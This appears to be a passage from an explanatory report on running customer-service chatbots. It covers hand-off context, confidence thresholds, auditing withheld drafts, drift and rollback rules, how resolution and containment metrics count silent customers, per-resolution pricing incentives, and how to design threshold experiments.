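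Late hand-offs cannot explain all the dissatisfaction. Ratings fell by 0.86 points even in chats that the bot completed alone, although these customers were no more likely to come back with the same issue. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the bot's style of communication. A company that judged this bot only by repeat contacts would miss the problem.

Wang and colleagues also found that human agents who took over after a frustration alarm sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm. In transcripts graded by a language model, these agents asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy. The researchers think that agents make less effort when they expect to fail. Another possibility is that there was less left to say late in the conversation.

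A company could test the effect of timing by randomly making the frustration alarm more sensitive in some chats, then comparing all the chats under the two settings, including those without an alarm. Comparing only the chats that triggered an alarm would bring back the selection problem. The company should also count the extra hand-offs. A newer language model might need fewer hand-offs than the one Alibaba used in 2024.

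### What the human agent needs

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that human agents receive an easy-to-read summary of the conversation, the customer's details and everything the bot has tried or done. For the customer with the double charge, the human agent would need:

- the request in the customer's own words and the full transcript
- the customer's identity and any security checks they have passed
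- the records that the bot looked up, in this case two completed payments
- any answers the bot gave, including its mistaken claim that the second charge was only a pending authorisation
- any action the bot has completed or left unfinished, so that nobody issues the refund twice
- the reason for the hand-off, such as two rejected answers

A summary saves reading time, but human agents, like the employees who approve refunds, also need the original records in case the bot's summary is wrong.

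Several platforms already pass on much of this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, and that Intercom's Fin can add a generated summary. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps an email conversation in the same thread, with its full history. The paper points out that none of these examples shows whether the human agent has understood the case.

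The bot also has to stop replying after the transfer, or the customer could receive two conflicting answers. In Rasa's sample code, the bot tells the customer about the transfer, passes on the record of the conversation and then stops responding.

### What to tell the customer

According to *Agentic Metacognition*, the system should tell the customer that they are being transferred and why. A useful message might be "I can't explain the second payment, so I'm passing you to a colleague in billing. They can see this conversation, and the wait is about four minutes." The company should not promise that the colleague can see the conversation unless the transcript reaches them.

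The customer should also know when a person has taken over. Alibaba's bot sometimes left customers doubting who was serving them or whether the service was competent. A clear introduction might help, but the experiment did not test one.

### Whether passing on context helps

These sources recommend or describe passing on context, but none of them measures its effect. The Alibaba experiment does not isolate that effect either, because it did not compare hand-offs with and without a record of the conversation.

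A company can test summaries by adding them to a random half of its hand-offs while giving every human agent the full transcript. It should measure handling time, repeat contacts and how often the human agent asks for something the customer has already said. It should also grade the final answers, since a fluent but wrong summary could save time but cause more errors. If summaries cut the average chat from 6 minutes to 5.5, the average wait for the earlier team of eight human agents with 60 hand-offs an hour would fall from about 1.1 minutes to 0.6.

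## Keeping the threshold right after launch

Once a threshold is live, customers see only the drafts that score at or above it. The company can find out how those answers turned out, but not how the withheld drafts would have. If the bot gets much better at refund questions, the company may keep handing them off for years, because its records don't show that the bot could now answer them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

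Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes two ways to fill in missing outcomes. One is to assume that a case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently reject it. A company that counts every hand-off as a mistake avoided makes a similar assumption with less justification. In the 2,000-conversation reliability table, 65% of the drafts below a raw threshold of 0.9 were right.

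The other way is to send low-scoring drafts to a few randomly chosen customers and see what happens, but many of those customers would get wrong answers. Grading the drafts without sending them avoids this. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach in medicine, with experts judging how patients would have fared when nobody could observe their recovery. Grading drafts is easier, because graders can use the account and the policy to check whether a draft is correct.

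### A monthly audit

Each month, the company grades random samples of the answers the bot sent and the drafts it withheld. With an explicit threshold, the withheld draft exists, so the system only has to save it. A bot that decides for itself when to transfer may never have written a draft. In that case, the company can get one by rerunning the conversation up to the transfer with the transfer tool switched off.

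Suppose the bot from the reliability table handles 10,000 conversations a month with a raw threshold of 0.9. Since launch, the company has added help pages about refunds. Graders check 300 sent answers and 300 withheld drafts.

| Raw score | Conversations a month | Graded | Right | Share right | Share right at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 (sent) | 4,000 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 87% |
| 0.8–0.9 (withheld) | 2,500 | 125 | 110 | 88% | 74% |
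| Below 0.8 (withheld) | 3,500 | 175 | 104 | 59% | 59% |

The sent answers look 3 points more accurate than at launch, but that could easily be chance. The real change is in the middle band, just below the threshold. With the earlier costs of $40 for an error and $6 for a hand-off, the bot should answer when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Accuracy in the middle band is plausibly between about 81% and 93%, so the company should lower the raw threshold to 0.8. Answering these 2,500 customers costs $12,000 a month in errors, while handing them off costs $20,000.

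A sample of 300 measures a 10% error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. That is enough to notice a large change, but not to show that the bot meets a strict error limit.

### Grading hand-offs automatically

Software can also check whether each hand-off followed the company's rules. *SCOPE*, published in October 2026, turns a written policy into a small program. In its customer-service test, the bot should transfer customers who have raised the same unresolved request at least three times, and no one else. A cheap language model judges whether a transfer was needed and whether one happened, and ordinary code compares the two answers.

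The table shows accuracy on 286 test conversations with three models answering the questions. AFlow is a rival method that searches for a good sequence of model calls.

| Method | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in one prompt | 56% | 66% | 69% |
| AFlow | 86% | 92% | 87% |
| SCOPE | 82% | 89% | 95% |

Splitting the policy into two questions helped a lot, although AFlow did better with two of the three models. The program built for GPT-5.4-nano also worked with other models. It reached 91% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% when reading the whole policy and cost an estimated 46 times as much.

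Almost half of the test conversations contained a wrong decision, far more than a company should expect in practice. Suppose the bot makes the wrong hand-off decision in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and the checker is 95% accurate on both right and wrong decisions. It finds about 48 of the 50 but also flags about 48 correct decisions. At 82% accuracy, it finds 41 and wrongly flags 171. A person still has to read the flagged conversations.

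The policy can also be debatable. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The tracking page then reports a delivery, and the customer asks for the refund twice more. The customer's message about the delivery report does not count towards the three because it brings new information that changes the situation, so under the policy the bot is right not to transfer. Many companies would want a person to take that case. The checker also does not assess whether the bot's answer would have been right, so it cannot replace the audit of withheld drafts.

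### What breaks a threshold

The launch itself can be the first large change. Salesforce Ben, a trade news site, quotes a practitioner who has seen bots that were high-80s to 90% accurate in testing drop to 50–60% once live. This is an anecdote, but it is a good reason to run the first audit within days of launch.

Later changes leave different traces in the scores and the grades.

| Change | Distribution of scores | Graded errors |
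|---|---|---|
| New model version | Jumps on the day of the release, on most topics | The share right at a given score changes on most topics |
| Changed help page or policy | Often stays the same | Rise on one topic, even at high scores |
| New product | More low scores, and some misleading high ones for similar products | Cluster in questions about the product |
| Seasonal demand | Shifts overall but stays the same within each topic | The overall rate changes but stays the same within each topic |

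Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, can evaluate and deploy a new model in under 24 hours, according to OpenAI. The first sign of a model change is usually a shift in the share of drafts above the threshold. With 2,500 conversations a week and a usual share of 40%, chance moves that share by about 2 points, so a jump to 50% needs an explanation. The bot may have improved or become more overconfident, and grading its drafts is the only way to tell which.

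Changed policies are harder to notice because the score may not move if the bot still reads the old page. BTW Media reports that Intercom's bot, Fin, picks up edits to Intercom's own help articles almost immediately but refreshes public web pages weekly. A company that keeps its return policy on an ordinary web page could therefore give wrong answers for up to a week after changing it.

### When to re-test and when to roll back

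A workable schedule would be:

- **Every day:** compare the share of drafts above the threshold with the previous weeks, for each main topic.
- **Every month:** grade the two random samples.
- **Before a new model, prompt or search setting goes live:** run it on several hundred recent conversations, grade the new drafts and choose the threshold again.
- **On the day a policy changes:** test questions about it, and hand off the topic until the answers are right.
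- **Before a busy season:** recalculate the expected error rate with last year's mix of topics.

The pre-release test needs more than a few questions. Fin's testing tool accepts up to 50 questions per group, according to BTW Media. Even 50 right answers in a row would show only that the error rate is probably below 6%.

The company should write the rollback rule before the release, when nobody is yet defending the new version. Suppose the old version got 10% of its answers wrong. The company grades the first 200 answers from the new one and rolls back if 30 or more are wrong. It then has about a 2% chance of rolling back if the error rate is still 10%, and about a 97% chance if the rate has doubled to 20%. The company should immediately stop answers on a topic after one confirmed severe error, such as telling a customer that they have flood cover when they don't.

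A rollback has to restore the old threshold along with the old model, because the threshold was set for that model. A rollback does not help if the cause is a changed policy or a new product. The company then has to fix the documents and hand off the affected topic to human agents until it has done so. The same applies if a vendor has withdrawn the old model.

Cognizant's *How to time the chatbot-to-human handoff* (2026) recommends that the system continuously adjust its hand-off rules based on what happens after each transfer. Those outcomes cover only the customers the bot transferred, so the adjustments would be subject to the selective labels problem unless the company also ran random audits.

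### How silence becomes success

Grading is slow, so managers usually watch containment, resolution, repeat contact and satisfaction instead. The difficulty is deciding how to count customers who stop replying.

Suppose a bot answers 100 customers. Thirty confirm that the answer helped, 15 ask for a person and get one, and 55 leave without replying. The answer solved the problem for 35 of those 55. Within a week, four of the other 20 return to the same chat and eight phone the company. The remaining eight give up.

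| Measure | Result | Treatment of silent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Containment when the chats first end | 85% | All count as successes |
| Resolution under Intercom's rule | 81% | Count unless they return to the same conversation |
| No hand-off and no repeat contact within seven days | 73% | Count unless they return through any channel |
| Problems the bot really solved | 65% | 35 of 55 count |
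| Confirmed resolution | 30% | None count |

Satisfaction scores can also be misleading because they include only the customers who answer the survey. Suppose 65 of 100 customers had their problem solved. If 20 of them answer and say they are satisfied, and only three of the other 35 answer and say they are not, the satisfaction score is 87%.

Vendors also define "resolution" differently. Salesforce counts any interaction that ends without a hand-off as a resolution, which is closer to containment, and tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately. Intercom's *Fin pricing* treats 24 hours of silence after an answer as an assumed resolution and charges $0.99 for it. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that Intercom charges only when the customer confirms, but Intercom's billing rules contradict this.

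Zendesk introduced a stricter system in May 2026. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation. If it judges that the bot solved the problem, Zendesk records a verified resolution. Otherwise, it records a contained resolution, which does not count against the client's paid allowance. This catches some failures that would be missed if a customer's silence counted as success. But a confident wrong answer about a return deadline can still look satisfactory in the transcript.

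Repeat contact is the most useful of these measures for finding errors that nobody reported, if the company links chats, emails and calls from the same customer. Under the earlier rules described in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, visits through different channels, browsers or devices count as separate interactions, so a phone call after a failed chat would not show up as a repeat contact. The number of days to track depends on the topic. Seven may be enough for a login problem, but a customer who got the wrong return deadline may not find out for a month.

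A high resolution rate doesn't necessarily reduce the workload much. VentureBeat reported that Salesforce's support bot resolved 84% of queries nine months after its launch, while support cases fell by 5%. The two figures may be compatible, because many people who ask the bot a question would never have opened a case. But a company that staffed for an 84% drop in cases would have far too few agents.

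### What containment targets and fees reward

A manager with a containment target can meet it by lowering the threshold. In the first table of 1,000 invented conversations, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises coverage from 69% to 88%. The bot gives 120 more right answers and 70 more wrong ones.

Per-resolution pricing gives the vendor a similar incentive. If 90% of those right answers and 60% of the wrong ones count as resolutions at $0.99 each, the vendor earns about $150 more. With the earlier costs, the company saves about $1,520 on hand-offs and human errors but loses $2,800 to the bot's mistakes. After paying the extra fees, it is about $1,430 worse off. This example does not show that any vendor acts on the incentive.

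Vendors can reply that they also lose revenue when a customer comes back. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It also charges nothing when Fin detects frustration and transfers the customer, although it would have earned $0.99 if the same customer had left. Zendesk likewise has a free tier for contained resolutions. Over time, bad answers also reduce the number of conversations a vendor can charge for. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience.

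The reply is partly right, but refunds do not remove the incentive. In the example of 100 customers, Intercom's rule would cancel four charges but keep the charges for the eight customers who phoned and the eight who gave up. Even with a perfect refund, the vendor would earn nothing from a wrong answer, the same as from an ordinary hand-off. It would therefore still gain by sending a draft with a 10% chance of being right.

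A contract can correct this with a penalty for wrong answers. For a fee f and a desired threshold t, the penalty is

- f × t/(1 − t)

With a fee of $0.99 and a threshold of 0.8, the vendor would pay $3.96 for each wrong answer found in an audit sample, which is $0.99 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8). The total would then be scaled up to all the answers the sample represents. Kalai and colleagues propose the same formula for grading language models.

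### Testing two thresholds on live customers

An A/B test can compare a threshold of 0.8 with one of 0.9 on real outcomes. The company should randomise customers rather than conversations, so that someone who returns stays under the same threshold. It should also record the score of the first draft before applying either threshold. Only customers whose first draft scores between 0.8 and 0.9 are treated differently at that point, and the company can compare the two groups within this band without introducing selection bias.

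Comparing only customers in the band makes the test much shorter. Suppose the lower threshold raises repeat contact in the band from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company needs about 3,900 customers from the band in each group, which takes about three months for a bot with 10,000 conversations a month. If the company compared all customers, the difference would shrink to half a percentage point and the test would take more than a year.

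The company should decide the test's length in advance and follow every customer for at least 30 days. The main outcomes are graded errors, repeat contact through any channel, refunds and complaints, and, if the test is large enough, later purchases. Resolution rates are not enough because they count some wrong answers as successes. Yarullin reports a higher resolution rate from Intercom's router test but does not say how long the test ran or how many customers came back.

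Waiting times need a different test design because both groups share one queue. With the earlier team of eight human agents, the average wait is 3.8 minutes if the higher threshold for everyone produces 70 hand-offs an hour, and 0.3 minutes if the lower one produces 50. With half the customers under each threshold, the team receives 60 hand-offs an hour and both groups wait about 1.1 minutes. The test then shows no difference in waiting, although switching everyone from the higher threshold to the lower one would cut the average wait by 3.5 minutes.

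Giving each group its own human agents would separate the queues, but two teams of four with 30 hand-offs an hour each would have average waits of about 3.1 minutes. A more practical solution is a switchback experiment, which switches the whole service between the two thresholds, for example every half-day in random order. Ride-hailing and delivery companies often use this design. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) show in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* that the usual analysis of such experiments wastes information and that a model of the queue can give more precise estimates. They also show that such a model can be used to estimate the effect on the whole system from small random changes for individual customers. They model a single server and measure the number of customers served, so a company would have to adapt the model to a team and to waiting times.

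A switchback is a poor way to measure repeat contact, because a customer who got a wrong answer under one threshold may return days later, when the other is in use. The company can use the switchback for waiting times and the customer-level test for errors and repeat contact.

Both results depend on staffing. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, discuss a trial that gave heart-attack patients reminders and access to support staff. It found no benefit, but a later analysis found that patients who got help quickly were more likely to resume their medication. Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting the level of service alongside the effect. A company that tests its thresholds in December with an overstretched team should record the waiting times and repeat the test before using the result in a quiet month.
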